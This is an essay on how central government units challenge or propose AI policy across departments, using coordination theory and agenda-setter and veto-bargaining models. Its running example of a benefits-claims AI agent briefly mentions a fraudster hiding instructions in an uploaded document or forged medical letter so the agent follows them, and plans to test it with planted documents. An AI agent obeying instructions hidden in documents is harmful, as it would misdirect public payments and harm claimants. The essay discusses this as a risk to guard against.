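# Central government units that coordinate AI policy: the power to challenge, the power to propose, and the fit with AI safety

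## Central units and the coordination of departments

A central unit is a small staff that works for the head of government, or for the cabinet as a whole, on a defined task that runs across many departments. Governments create such units when several departments share responsibility for a subject, such as artificial intelligence, and nobody has the job of making their policies agree. Some units write policy and propose it to ministers, while others may only question what the departments propose. Whether a unit that may only ask questions is worth having depends on how ministers and departments deal with one another without it.

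### Departments, ministers and cabinet

Parliamentary governments divide their work among departments, which many countries call ministries. Each department covers a subject, such as health or defence, and is headed by a minister who answers to parliament for it. Each policy has a lead department, whose officials normally write the proposal and whose minister has to defend it. The senior ministers meet as the cabinet, under the prime minister, to settle questions that affect the whole government. Once they have decided, the convention of collective responsibility requires every minister, including any who argued against the decision, to support it in public or resign.

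So one minister is in charge of a policy and all ministers answer for it. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The Cabinet Office and the Centre of Government* (2010) lists both principles among the key features of British government. They are hard to reconcile, because ministers end up answering for a great deal that they know little about. A transport minister, for example, has a department of officials who can prepare her for a cabinet discussion of transport with figures and a history of what earlier governments tried. If cabinet is discussing a welfare plan, she has the welfare minister's paper, which his officials wrote to get the plan through, and perhaps a page from her own officials on how it would affect transport. Nobody in her department is responsible for assessing whether it is a good welfare plan.

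Hustedt and Tiessen (2006), in *Central Government Coordination in Denmark, Germany and Sweden*, use organisation theory's term "selective perception" for the way an organisation's boundaries shape what the people inside it notice and value. Procedure does little to correct this. Peters (2018), in *The challenge of policy coordination*, mentions a simple rule that a minister must give colleagues 48 hours' notice of a proposal, so that they can see how it fits with their existing programmes. Two days is a short time even for that question, which is narrower than whether the proposal will work.

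Peters gives several reasons why officials often don't share what their department knows: information is a source of power, they fear for their budgets, and their professional training gives them firm ideas about what the problem is. (Health officials and police officers see illegal drug use very differently.) Sharing can also be costly for the department that does it. *Beyond the Silos* (Kelsey and Hodgkin, 2024) describes the economic intelligence staff in Britain's Ministry of Defence, which began in 1946 and had 348 people by the end of 1948. Its work was useful to the whole of government, but the ministry was paying for analysis that other departments used, and when budgets tightened the ministry's leading officials saw the staff as something they could cut back. By the end of the Cold War the British state had no clear authority on economic intelligence.

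### The centre and its four jobs

The centre of government is the set of offices that serve the head of government and the cabinet as a whole. In Britain it consists of the Prime Minister's Office at No. 10 Downing Street, the Cabinet Office, and the Treasury (the finance ministry). The Cabinet Office began in December 1916 as a secretariat that recorded the cabinet's decisions, sent them to the departments that had to carry them out, and circulated papers before meetings. Until then, nobody had kept a formal record of what the cabinet decided.

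Senior officials disagree about whom these offices serve. Three former Cabinet Secretaries told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that the Prime Minister's Office serves the prime minister alone and the Cabinet Office serves the cabinet collectively. Gus O'Donnell, then Cabinet Secretary, described No. 10 as a "business unit" inside a single Cabinet Office, and Jeremy Heywood, the official who ran No. 10, called the border between them "very porous". The disagreement matters because a minister will probably respond differently to an awkward question from staff who serve the whole cabinet than to the same question asked on the prime minister's behalf.

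Central units do four jobs, and one office often does more than one of them. The oldest is running committees, which includes setting agendas, circulating papers and recording decisions. The second is advising on strategy beyond the current business of any one department, as the Strategy Unit that Tony Blair set up in 2002 did. The third is challenging proposals, which means examining what another body wants to do and putting objections, evidence or questions to the people who decide. The Central Policy Review Staff, which worked in the Cabinet Office from 1971 to 1983, combined challenge with strategic advice. The fourth is chasing delivery, or finding out whether departments have done what ministers decided. Blair created the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit for this in 2001.

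The jobs are hard to combine. A committee secretary depends on the trust of departments, whose officials have to believe that the minutes are fair, and a secretary who also challenges departments will lose some of that trust. A delivery unit that presses each department on its own targets could also make coordination worse. Peters argues that performance targets have been especially bad for coordination, because people who must meet a target for their own organisation tend to ignore collective goals.

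Having a centre does not guarantee that anyone does these jobs well. *Power with purpose*, a 2024 report by the London think tank the Institute for Government based on a year of taking evidence, argues that the British centre fails to set and keep to an overall strategy and that the Treasury fills the gap. It adds that the Treasury's habit of settling budgets with departments one at a time makes problems that cross departments harder to tackle.

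### Negative and positive coordination

Suppose a department that pays benefits wants AI agents to handle claims. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out a task in several steps and uses other software to do so. The agent would read a claim, check it against government records, write to the claimant for missing documents and, in simple cases, approve the payment. The case is invented, but the way it divides knowledge between departments is realistic enough. The benefits department has a backlog and knows the rules on entitlement. Officials in the science ministry know how to test the models. Those in the security ministry worry that a fraudster could hide instructions in an uploaded document and that the agent would follow them. The finance ministry has to weigh the promised savings against the losses from wrong payments. The data protection ministry has to say whether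 the law lets software make decisions about a person's income based on medical records.

These five can coordinate in two ways, which the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished in 1973 and returned to in *Games Real Actors Could Play* (1994). In negative coordination, the lead department drafts the proposal and the others check it only for harm to their own interests. In positive coordination, the departments work on the problem together and look for a joint policy that none would have written alone.

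Under negative coordination, the benefits department might circulate its plan and security officials might object to an agent that can release money, so the department removes that power. Data protection officials want a human being to sign off every decision, and the department agrees. The finance ministry consents on condition that the scheme needs no new money. The science ministry sees no harm to itself and says nothing. The resulting agent sorts claims and drafts decisions for a clerk to approve. Each ministry has protected its own interest, but nobody has asked whether a clerk with several hundred drafts a day will read them, because none of the objectors is responsible for that question.

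The method has real merits. As Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, point out, it costs little time, and it lets through only those changes that leave no participating department worse off. Its weakness is how quickly it narrows the field. In the German federal government, the cabinet was generally unwilling to act while departments were still in dispute, so an objection worked much like a veto. Scharpf and Mohr put a rough number on the effect. Assume that the departments' preferences are unrelated and that the possible policies lie scattered at random. A proposal that suits the lead department then has a one in two chance of suiting any other department, and with n departments in all, the chance that everyone accepts it is

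(1/2)^(n−1).

For the five departments in the benefits case, the chance of approval is 1/16, or about 6%. This doesn't predict how many real proposals fail, because departments share some aims and officials trim a plan before they circulate it. But it does explain why they trim, since under these assumptions each extra department with a veto halves the plan's chance of approval.

Scharpf and Mohr briefly note another defect of pure negative coordination. If outside circumstances get worse, it blocks any change to a standing decision for as long as some department is still better off without the change. Suppose the ministries approve the agent and a year later someone finds a new way to deceive it. The benefits department, which has by then cut its clerks, can refuse to reopen the matter.

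In positive coordination, the five departments would instead ask what kind of claims system to build together, and could reach a plan that none would have reached by defending its own interests. Data protection officials need a record that explains each decision to the claimant. Security officials need a log of everything the agent did, in case of an attack, and finance officials need evidence about fraud and error. One well-designed record could serve all three. Security officials could plant false documents among old claims, and the science ministry could test the agent on them. The agent might begin with payments that are easy to correct, and part of the savings could pay for people to hear appeals.

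Positive coordination is also much harder to achieve. Renate Mayntz and Scharpf, who studied German interdepartmental task forces in the 1970s, considered it both the most desirable form and the most difficult. Members had to invent a policy together while protecting their home departments. These tasks conflict because a joint search requires people to be open about what they know and what they could accept, and a colleague bargaining for a larger share can exploit that openness. In the benefits case, the department would have to admit how many mistakes its clerks already make in front of the ministry that sets its budget. The work also grows quickly. If five departments have three options each, there are 243 (3^5) combinations to compare.

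Scharpf and Mohr used a computer simulation to look for a middle way between the two. They found that small groups could practise positive coordination among themselves and then clear the result with everyone else, offering compensation to those who objected. This achieved relatively large gains with a moderate amount of negotiation. In the benefits case, perhaps three of the ministries would draft together and the other two would check the draft. The simulated actors were simple mathematical ones, but Scharpf and Mohr say real policy-making often follows the same pattern.

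Governments mostly practise negative coordination. Hustedt and Tiessen found that it dominates in Denmark, Germany and Sweden, three countries with quite different constitutional traditions. Switzerland has a formal procedure, called co-reporting, in which ministries comment on one another's proposals. According to SGI's *How effectively do ministry officials/civil servants coordinate policy proposals?*, part of a comparative survey of governments, the procedure identifies conflicts with other policies but involves no systematic search for ways in which policies could help each other.

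### Metcalfe's scale

Negative and positive coordination are two points on the nine-step Policy Coordination Scale, which Les Metcalfe set out in a chapter of the OECD's *Regulatory Co-operation for an Interdependent World* (1994). Metcalfe, a professor of public management who had once worked in the British Prime Minister's Efficiency Unit, based the scale on a comparison of the twelve countries then in the European Community. This report describes the steps in terms of departments.

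| Step | What happens | What it demands of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent decisions | Each department makes policy within its own remit | A clear division of responsibilities |
| 2. Communication | Departments tell one another what they are doing | Reliable channels that officials actually use |
| 3. Consultation | Departments reply with criticism and advice, and the author takes it into account | A norm that officials answer promptly, and time for them to do so |
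| 4. Avoiding divergence | Departments agree on one public line | A rule that they clear their positions before speaking |
| 5. Search for agreement | Departments work out common aims and policies, voluntarily | A committee or task force with senior people on it |
| 6. Arbitration | A third party settles what the departments could not | A person or body whose rulings they accept |
| 7. Setting limits | The centre fixes what departments must not do, for instance through a budget ceiling | Good enough information to see whether they comply |
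| 8. Common priorities | The government agrees on its main lines of policy, and departments work to them | A lasting body that can draw on what all departments know |
| 9. Overall strategy | The centre decides and departments carry out | Full information and a single well-defined objective |

Metcalfe included the ninth step for completeness and thought no government ever reached it. He called step 5 positive coordination, and steps 4 and 6 negative coordination because both react to particular disputes. His use of "negative" is looser than Scharpf's, because at step 4 the departments may do no more than hide a quarrel from outsiders.

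Up to step 5, the departments do most of the work, and the centre has to keep the rules clear and make sure papers circulate. From step 6, the centre needs authority. In the benefits case, if the finance and data protection ministries can't agree on who pays for human reviewers, somebody has to decide. At step 7, a general limit would replace these decisions, perhaps a rule that no agent in any department may stop a person's payments without a human decision. At step 8, the government would decide how far it wants to automate its dealings with citizens before the benefits department drafts anything.

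The scale's most useful feature is that each step depends on all those below it, so a government can't adopt the upper steps alone. Peters gives an example of what happens when a lower step is missing. After the attacks of September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security decided that Americans would need passports to travel to Canada and Mexico. It failed to tell the State Department, which issues passports and suddenly had to produce millions more. An arbiter at step 6 could not have prevented this, because the officials with a reason to complain did not know about the decision.

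A higher step is not always better. Metcalfe saw no need for arbitration or central priorities where departments can settle a matter by making policy together. Peters warns that coordination can undo the advantages of specialisation, and argues that some duplication is worth keeping where failure would be serious. For example, two teams that test the benefits agent independently may catch faults that one would miss.

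A unit that can only challenge works mainly at step 3. It adds a reply that no department has a reason to write, and whoever arbitrates at step 6 can use its findings. If the scale is right, such a unit depends heavily on the two steps below, because it must know who is responsible for what and see proposals early. British experience offers some support for this. In 1968 the government set up a second Joint Intelligence Committee, JIC (B), to assess economic and scientific questions for all departments. According to Kelsey and Hodgkin, departments rarely used its findings, the Treasury was especially resistant, and the government closed it in 1980. The committee also had too few staff and its papers were not very good, so departments' resistance doesn't fully explain its failure.

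### Why AI safety crosses departments

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or behaviour their operators didn't intend. Climate policy probably involves as many departments, but most climate questions come back to a quantity that every ministry can count, tonnes of greenhouse gas. AI safety has no such common measure. Unusually, departments with nothing else in common may also rely on the same model. The model behind the benefits agent might also summarise patients' notes in a hospital and write code for a bank, and a flaw in it would appear in all three places at once, under different ministers. The people who understand the flaw mostly work at the company that built the model or in a specialist testing body, so the minister who answers for the harm often doesn't have the evidence. The gravest cases fit no minister's portfolio.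 The Institute for Government expects AI to have a major impact and says that it might increase the threat from extreme risks, but a benefits minister has little reason to spend her department's money on those. She can decide on her own how long claimants should wait for an answer, but she needs the security and science ministries to find out whether a forged medical letter could take control of the agent, and neither of them answers to parliament for late payments.

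## What it means to challenge a proposal but not originate one

A central unit that can only challenge policy may raise objections, present evidence and ask questions about another body's proposal. It may not originate policy, which means putting its own proposal before the people who decide. For example, it could warn ministers that a forged medical letter might take control of an AI agent that handles benefits claims, but it could not propose rules for such agents.

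Both definitions depend on what reaches the people who decide. Officials who privately help the benefits department repair a weak plan are doing useful work, but they aren't challenging the plan unless they could also take their objections to ministers. Similarly, staff who sketch a rival scheme to check whether the department's costs are plausible haven't originated a proposal as long as the sketch stays within the unit. They should still be free to think about alternatives, because it is hard to see what a plan lacks without some idea of a better one.

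Canadian officials use the phrase "challenge function" for part of the work of the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, one official said that the office's staff work with any department that brings an item to cabinet, make sure ministers will have full information on costs and benefits, and ask some difficult questions. Another official, also on openparliament.ca, said that analysts do this whenever a department wants to move into a new area of policy or legislation. A draft message in the office's *Briefing book for the Clerk of the Privy Council 2025* (2025) reminds staff that everything that goes through cabinet goes through them first. The office also advises the prime minister, so its role is not limited to challenge.

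### Veto, clearance, advice, audit and the second line

A veto is the power to stop a proposal. A unit can challenge a proposal without one, although it may object at length and still lose the argument. Using a veto doesn't necessarily involve a challenge either, since the body that holds it can refuse a proposal without giving any reason.

Clearance is the process by which ministers agree to a colleague's proposal. In Britain they often do this by letter, in what officials call a write-round. According to the political news site PoliticsHome, the minister who wants a decision sends the proposal to the other ministers concerned, and any who disagree explain why in writing to the chair of the relevant cabinet committee. These ministers mostly speak for their own departments, so the usual result is negative coordination. A challenge unit has no department to protect and can ask whether the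 plan will work. But it would also lengthen a process that many in government already find slow. PoliticsHome reports that officials complain that write-rounds sometimes delay decisions by several weeks, even though departments have usually settled their disagreements beforehand. In 2026 the UK government announced that it would reform collective agreement to speed up decisions.

Advice on request starts only when somebody asks for it, and a persuasive paper gives a minister no reason to suspect a problem and ask. Challenge starts when a department makes a proposal, whether or not anybody is worried about it. Audit usually comes after the department has spent the money or put the system into use. An auditor's report on the benefits agent might improve the next agent, but before ministers decide on this one, they need to know that the department's estimate of fraud is wrong.

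A challenge unit most closely resembles the "second line of defence" in risk management. The *Three Lines Model* of the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, divides the control of risk among three lines. The first is the managers who run an activity, the second is specialists who offer them expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, and the third is internal audit, which is independent of management. A July 2026 revision keeps this structure and still counts challenge among the second line's tasks, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). The UK government's *Quick Guide Central Government’s Assurance Directory* shows that British central government uses the model too.

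Unlike a central unit, the second line is part of management and helps managers control the risks of an activity. Its leaders may report directly to the board, but the IIA's original paper says they are never fully independent of management. A risk team inside the benefits department could press for better tests of the agent, but the head of the department would decide how to respond to the team's findings, and the cabinet might never see them. A central unit can tell ministers that the department shouldn't use the agent at all.

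### Timing, publicity and force

Units that challenge proposals see them at different stages. In a 2006 guide, the Privy Council Office tells Canadian departments to consult its analyst early, to define the proposal. Changes are easy at that stage because no minister has announced anything, but an analyst who helped define a proposal will find it awkward to criticize it later. An analyst who sees only the final draft can judge the version ministers will decide on, but by then the department has more to lose and will resist changes more strongly.

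According to the Government of Grenada's *Review by the Cabinet Office*, the office's staff review every submission before it goes on the cabinet's agenda. This review takes little time if they have already examined a draft and discussed "any required amendments" with the ministry.

Challenge can also be private or published. British governments keep their collective decisions private. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025) records that when a member of parliament asked in February 2025 whether the write-round process had changed, the minister declined to give details, to preserve a "safe space" for such decisions. Privacy makes it easier for a department to hand over awkward facts and for a minister to change her mind, but it also lets ministers ignore a good objection without consequence. Publication makes a good objection harder to ignore and allows outsiders to check whether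 the unit's objections are sound, but it is hard to reconcile with collective responsibility. If the unit publishes a damning assessment and the cabinet goes ahead, every minister has to defend a policy that the government's own staff have called unsound.

Finally, a unit may have an advisory power to challenge, which ministers may disregard, or a blocking power, which can stop a proposal. Grenada's Secretary to the Cabinet has a power somewhere between these. The Secretary may return a submission that is incomplete or neglects key issues or options. This keeps the paper off the agenda until the ministry has done the missing work, but it doesn't formally settle what the policy should be.

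*Review of the cross-cutting functions and the operation of spend controls*, by the former Cabinet Office minister Francis Maude, argues for a stronger power for the central functions, the teams that oversee work such as procurement and communications across departments. Maude wants them to have a mandate to intervene before a department does damage. That seems reasonable for procurement, where there are professional standards to enforce. How strict the rules on AI agents should be is largely a political choice, and letting officials block that choice is harder to justify.

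### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built the standard model of the power to propose, which helps show how much a unit loses if it can't propose anything. The model describes local referendums on public spending. One body, the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback applies that the setter doesn't control, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. There is a single vote, and the setter knows what the voters want. Each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is above or below that level.

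The setter's power comes from what Romer and Rosenthal call "barriers to entry": nobody else can put an alternative on the ballot. Voters can't hold out for the budget they would like best, and the worse the outcome if they reject the setter's proposal, the more they will accept to avoid it. Oregon's school districts offered a possible test. To simplify the law slightly, a district could raise a sum related to its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year, without asking voters. By 1978 that came to about $37 for every dollar of the original base. In a district with no base, the board could make voters choose between its budget and no local money at all. Romer and Rosenthal therefore predicted that districts with a small base would spend more than similar districts with a large one, though they had not yet tested this.

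The same reasoning applies to rules for AI agents. In this example, possible rules range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest), and the existing rules stand at 2. The lead department would prefer 4, ministers 6 and the central unit 8. Ministers are treated as one person, and everyone is assumed to dislike a step too strict as much as a step too loose. The table shows how far each possible result is from what each of them wants, so everyone prefers a smaller number.

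| Rules set at | Department (wants 4) | Ministers (want 6) | Unit (wants 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose first that the unit has only a veto. The department proposes 4. The unit thinks this is four steps too loose, but a veto would leave the rules at 2, which is six steps too loose. It therefore lets the proposal through, and the department gets what it would have got without the unit.

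If the unit has no veto and ministers can amend the proposal, the unit explains what is wrong with the department's plan, and ministers respond by tightening the rules to 6. They stop at 6 because that is what they want, regardless of what the unit would prefer.

If the unit may instead put its own proposal to ministers, who must choose between it and the existing rules, it proposes 8. Ministers accept because 8 is only two steps too strict for them, while the existing 2 is four steps too loose. They would accept anything below 10.

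In this example, the unit gains a great deal from the right to originate, which moves the rules from 4 to 8, but ministers gain nothing because 4 and 8 are equally bad for them. The unit has replaced the department as the only body that can propose. If ministers could choose between the department's 4 and the unit's 8, they would have no reason to prefer either, and each side could win by moving closer to 6. The unit might offer 7, the department might answer with 5.5, and so on. Romer and Rosenthal asked whether competition to set the agenda would produce the result the median voter wants, and left the question open.

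The result of 4 is also much more robust than the result of 8. The unit will prefer 4 to 2 however it weighs excess strictness against excess laxity, because both are looser than it wants. Ministers' choice between 2 and 8 depends on those weights, because the existing rules at 2 are too loose for them and the unit's at 8 are too strict. They will keep the rules at 2 if a step of excess strictness bothers them more than twice as much as a step of excess laxity.

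### The proposal that is never made

Suppose the department is content with 2. It sends ministers nothing, so the unit has nothing to veto or criticise. The rules stay at 2, although ministers and the unit would both prefer anything from 3 to 9. This is worse for ministers than any result in the last three cases. Political scientists call the power to keep a subject off the agenda "gatekeeping", and being unable to counter it seems to me the most serious weakness of a unit that can only challenge.

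The department may fail to propose stricter rules even if it doesn't oppose them, because it is short of staff or busy with another bill, and it may not have decided anything at all. Rules can also become inadequate while their wording stays the same. For example, officials might have written the rules at 2 when agents could only draft letters, and developers might since have released agents that can make payments. The risk would have grown, but no paper would have gone to cabinet, so none would have reached the unit. Under negative coordination, others can at least see a department object when they want to revisit a decision, but here the department can leave the old rules in place by doing nothing. Ministers could order it to produce a proposal, but they would first have to notice the problem, and they vary in how readily they act on a warning.

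A veto is more useful when a department wants to loosen rules. If the existing rules are at 5 and the department proposes 1, a unit that wants 8 will veto the proposal, because 5 is closer to what it wants, and the rules will stay at 5. But ministers who want 6 would have rejected the proposal anyway, because they also prefer 5 to 1. Romer and Rosenthal prove the mirror image for budgets, that the setter can't get a larger budget through if the fallback is already at or above what the median voter wants.

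So if everyone understands the proposal, the veto changes the result only when ministers also want looser rules. If their favourite were 2, they would accept the department's 1, and the unit's veto would keep the rules at 5 against the elected government's wishes. Some people would welcome that as a safeguard, but it is a much larger power than "challenge" suggests. The veto can also only protect strict rules that already exist, so it has little to protect on a new subject with few rules.

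### What the model leaves out

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (1990) concedes that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. To predict a result, one has to specify what the setter and the voters want, the rules of the process, whether voters look ahead and, most important for a challenge unit, what each participant knows.

If everyone has full information, the unit's criticism is useless. Ministers who can amend the proposal will tighten it to 6 without help, and ministers who can only accept or reject it will accept 4 however good the criticism is. In the example, the unit is useful only because it tells ministers where the proposal lies on the line, which they didn't know or hadn't thought about.

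That is a fair description of many cabinet decisions. A department's paper isn't labelled "4", and two days' notice leaves little time to work that out. Government Transformation, which favours stronger central functions, argues that decision-makers at the centre depend too much on technical advice from the top of ministries, which may reflect what a ministry's leaders prefer, and that the centre lacks the knowledge to question this advice.

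A department may also have good reason to leave ministers uninformed. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* models a proposer who controls what the person with the veto can learn. The proposer offers no information if that person would accept the proposer's favourite policy anyway.

 

Applied to the line, the rule in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) means that ministers whose best guess at the right level is 3 or more will accept 4 without further evidence, assuming their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the chosen level and the right one. A department that wants 4 then has no reason to commission a study that might point to 8. A unit with its own evidence could change the decision even without a veto. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) adds the difficulty that some policies may not be viable and the person responding may be unable to tell. For example, a rule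 that every agent must explain its decisions could look strict on paper but be impossible to apply.

Lupia (1992) extends the agenda-setter model to voters who know more about the existing policy than about the new one, and who may hear credible endorsements. Ministers are often in a similar position. Suppose a paper is presented as tightening the rules but would loosen them from 2 to 1. Ministers can trust the unit when it tells them to reject the paper, even though they know it is stricter than they are, because both prefer 2 to 1. They should be more careful about its advice on how much to amend. If the unit persuades them that a proposal at 5 is really at 3, they will tighten it by three steps, aiming for their preferred 6, and end up at the unit's preferred 8.

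The model also allows only one offer, whereas a department that loses in cabinet can come back with another paper. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) studies a proposer who can keep making offers and doesn't know exactly what the other side wants. The other side may then refuse an offer in the hope of getting a better one. The department in the example would rather have 5 than stay at 2, so a unit that convincingly threatened to veto 4 might get 5. The threat is weak if everyone knows the unit prefers 4 to 2.

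Repeated offers can help the proposer as well. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a proposer who can make a series of proposals gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, provided that the range of possible policies is rich enough. She has little scope to do this when policies lie on a single line, because ministers have no reason to move once the rules reach 6. But real rules for agents have many parts, including which agents they cover, who tests them and who pays, so a department can offer different things to different ministers.

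### Hard cases

Some units may ask a department for a proposal, as the US regulatory review office does in its prompt letters. This goes beyond challenge in the strict sense, because no proposal exists yet, but it isn't origination if the unit names a problem and the department chooses the answer. For example, the unit could ask the department to explain what stops a forged document from triggering a payment. If it instead asked for a rule that a human must approve every payment, it would be choosing the policy itself. The power to ask partly solves the problem of the missing proposal, but a department content with 2 could still submit a paper that recommends 2.1. If ministers could only accept or refuse the paper, little would change. If they could amend it, the unit could criticise the paper and ministers could move to 6.

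A unit that publishes options is harder to classify. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), the proposer offers a menu, and the other side may pick any item or reject them all. Ministers who receive a menu of 4, 6 and 8 will choose 6. But if the unit writes the menu and lists only 8, 9 and 10, they will choose 8, as they would if it had proposed 8 alone. So a list of options counts as origination if ministers can adopt one directly. A published study of how other countries regulate agents doesn't count, at least until somebody attaches it to a cabinet paper as a set of choices. Grenada's Cabinet Office is challenging, not originating, when it returns a submission for neglecting options, because the ministry then has to write them.

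A challenge is hardest to distinguish from a proposal when the objection is so detailed that it amounts to a draft. A useful test is whether the department could meet the objection in more than one way, because a unit that will accept only one wording has written the policy itself. If the unit objects that claimants have no means of correcting an error, for example, the department could set up an appeals office, add a human check or delay payments until claimants have seen the decision.

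The test isn't perfect, because some flaws have only one remedy and the unit should be free to say so. The distinction then depends on whether the department can refuse and let ministers hear both arguments. It can if the unit is only advisory, but not if the unit can return the paper until the wording changes. Grenada's phrase "required amendments" suggests that a unit with the power to send papers back could easily end up writing them.

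## The argument for barring a challenger from making policy

The case for letting a central unit challenge policy but not make it rests on four claims:

1. A body with proposals of its own stops being a fair judge of other people's.
2. Departments invest in expertise only if the centre will not rewrite their work.
3. The minister who answers for a policy should be the one who proposes it.
4. Departments share drafts more freely with a body that is not a rival.

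The claims are largely independent, so the argument can still hold if one of them is wrong. But together they need to be fairly strong, because a unit that can't propose anything is much weaker. In the agenda-setter model, such a unit can do nothing about a department that is content with bad rules and proposes no change.

### The custodian of the debate

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the classic statement of the first claim, George (1972) asked how an American president can get good decisions out of officials who disagree. He proposed organising the disagreement through "multiple advocacy", in which the president makes sure that somebody argues for each serious option, helps advocates who lack staff or influence, and looks for faults in the process before they distort the choice. George identified nine kinds of fault in cases where presidents had to decide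 whether to intervene abroad or escalate a conflict.

George wanted one person to run this system, the president's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs, whom he called its "custodian" and others call an honest broker. He argued that the custodian should not also advise the president on policy, speak publicly for existing policies, protect the president's personal power or carry out decisions. A custodian who favours strict rules for AI agents, for example, may honestly find the security ministry's case more deserving, and he influences who attends the meeting and which advocate gets extra help. The benefits department will soon treat him as an opponent.

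A challenge unit differs from George's custodian, who finds somebody to argue against a plan if nobody is doing so, from outside the government if necessary. A challenge unit makes the case itself, and a unit that has attacked a department's last five papers may find it hard to be fair to the sixth. George's reasoning therefore also counts somewhat against challenge. It counts more against origination, because a critic can drop an objection once the department has fixed the flaw, while the author of a rival plan still has a reason to look for another flaw. George also saw a use for critics at the centre, writing in a note to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* that a competent analytical staff reporting directly to the executive could restrain advocates' partisan analyses.

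A neutral custodian may be weak. In *Comment*, Destler (1972) replied that George had defined the role carefully but had paid little attention to how anyone would get the leverage to perform it. Robert Cutler, who held the post under President Eisenhower, had an unusually well-defined and limited role, and Destler thought his influence fell far short of what George's custodian would need. In *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, George (1972) listed cases where multiple advocacy had helped, including the decision on Indochina in 1954 and the Cuban missile crisis. These cases suggest that argument among advisers improves decisions, but they are weaker evidence that the person running the argument must have no policy of his own.

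Thirty years later, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped governments find and avoid errors. It also found that the model was hard to evaluate because governments had applied it unevenly. The claim about impartiality is plausible and fits what most people know about referees, but nobody seems to have tested it cleanly.

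### Expertise and the right to amend

The claim about expertise comes from a formal model of the US House of Representatives, where committees draft bills and the full House votes on them. Under an open rule, the House may amend a bill as it likes. Under a closed rule, it must either pass the committee's bill as it stands or keep the existing law. The House has often restricted its own amendments since the late nineteenth century, which is puzzling because a majority could refuse to. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) argues that the House benefits because a committee has more reason to find out what its bill would do when it knows the House won't rewrite it.

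The basic agenda-setter model assumes that everyone knows the effects of each policy. Gilligan and Krehbiel drop that assumption. In the case of the benefits agent, suppose the right strictness for the rules depends on how dangerous such agents are, which could be anything from 0 to 10 with equal probability. Ministers want the rules to match the danger exactly, and the department wants them one step looser. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rules and the rules it wants, so a miss of three steps gives a loss of nine. The department can pay for a study that measures the danger. Ministers will know that it has done the study, but only the department will know the result.

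Under an open rule without a study, ministers set the rules at 5. With a study, they still can't take the department's word, because it would like them to think the danger is slightly lower than it is. It can credibly tell them only whether the danger is below or above 7. Ministers then choose 3.5 or 8.5, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the danger is exactly 7, the department wants 6, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by lying about which side of 7 the danger is on. Under a closed rule, the department can use everything it has learned, and it proposes rules exactly one step looser than ministers would like.

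| | Ministers' average loss | Department's average loss, before the cost of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Open rule, no study | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Open rule, study | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Closed rule, no study | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Closed rule, study | 1.0 | 0 |

The open-rule figures follow from Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas. The closed-rule figures come from a simplified version of their model, in which the existing rules are so bad that ministers will accept whatever the department proposes. The study is worth about 5.3 to the department under an open rule and 8.3 under a closed one. If it costs 6, the department will pay for it only under the closed rule, so ministers reduce their average loss from 8.3 to 1 by giving up the right to amend.

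Gilligan and Krehbiel find that the House benefits in a wide range of cases from restricting itself, provided that the committee's preferences aren't extremely different from its own and expertise isn't prohibitively expensive. The example illustrates the first condition. If the department wanted rules three steps looser than ministers did, ministers would lose 9 under the closed rule even with a study, and they would do better to ignore the department and choose 5.

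A central unit that drafts its own policies puts departments under something like an open rule. A department that expects the unit to replace its plan has less reason to pay for research.

The analogy is loose, however, because the House commits itself to a closed rule before it sees the bill, whereas a cabinet can rewrite a paper whenever it likes, even if the unit is forbidden to draft. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) also supports the closed rule, but only if the decision maker can commit in advance to how it will use its veto. The paper contrasts its result with an earlier one by Alonso and Matouschek, in which the best arrangement lets the proposer choose freely within an interval. That looks more like a cabinet that sets limits and lets the department decide within them.

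Departments also learn a lot just by running services. The benefits department will know how many claims its clerks get wrong whether or not anyone rewrites its papers. The incentive matters more for knowledge that is expensive and optional, such as tests of how a forged medical letter affects an agent.

Effective challenge could discourage research too. If the unit's criticism leads ministers to tighten the rules, the department gains less influence from its study, even though the unit never wrote a draft. The model therefore gives a reason to restrain interference from the centre in general, and doesn't clearly distinguish challenging policy from originating it. Gilligan and Krehbiel also note that a committee is more likely to acquire expertise if expertise is cheaper or if its members' preferences are closer to those of the House, so a government that wants better-informed departments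 could instead pay for their research.

### Who answers for the policy

If the benefits agent wrongly stops ten thousand payments, parliament will question the benefits minister. If a central unit designed the checks that failed, she can truthfully say that they weren't her idea, and their designer doesn't sit in parliament. She may also have put less effort into a plan that wasn't hers. In an interview that Destler cites, Henry Kissinger dismissed the belief that officials consistently follow a president's orders and complained about the time he spent making sure they did. The British government was worried enough about rival policymakers to promise Parliament in 1970 that its new central staff would not act as another department.

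However, ministers answer for other people's ideas all the time. They inherit programmes from their predecessors, carry out manifesto pledges that party staff drafted, and must defend their colleagues' decisions under collective responsibility. If the benefits minister agrees with the unit's plan and takes it to cabinet under her own name, parliament still knows whom to question.

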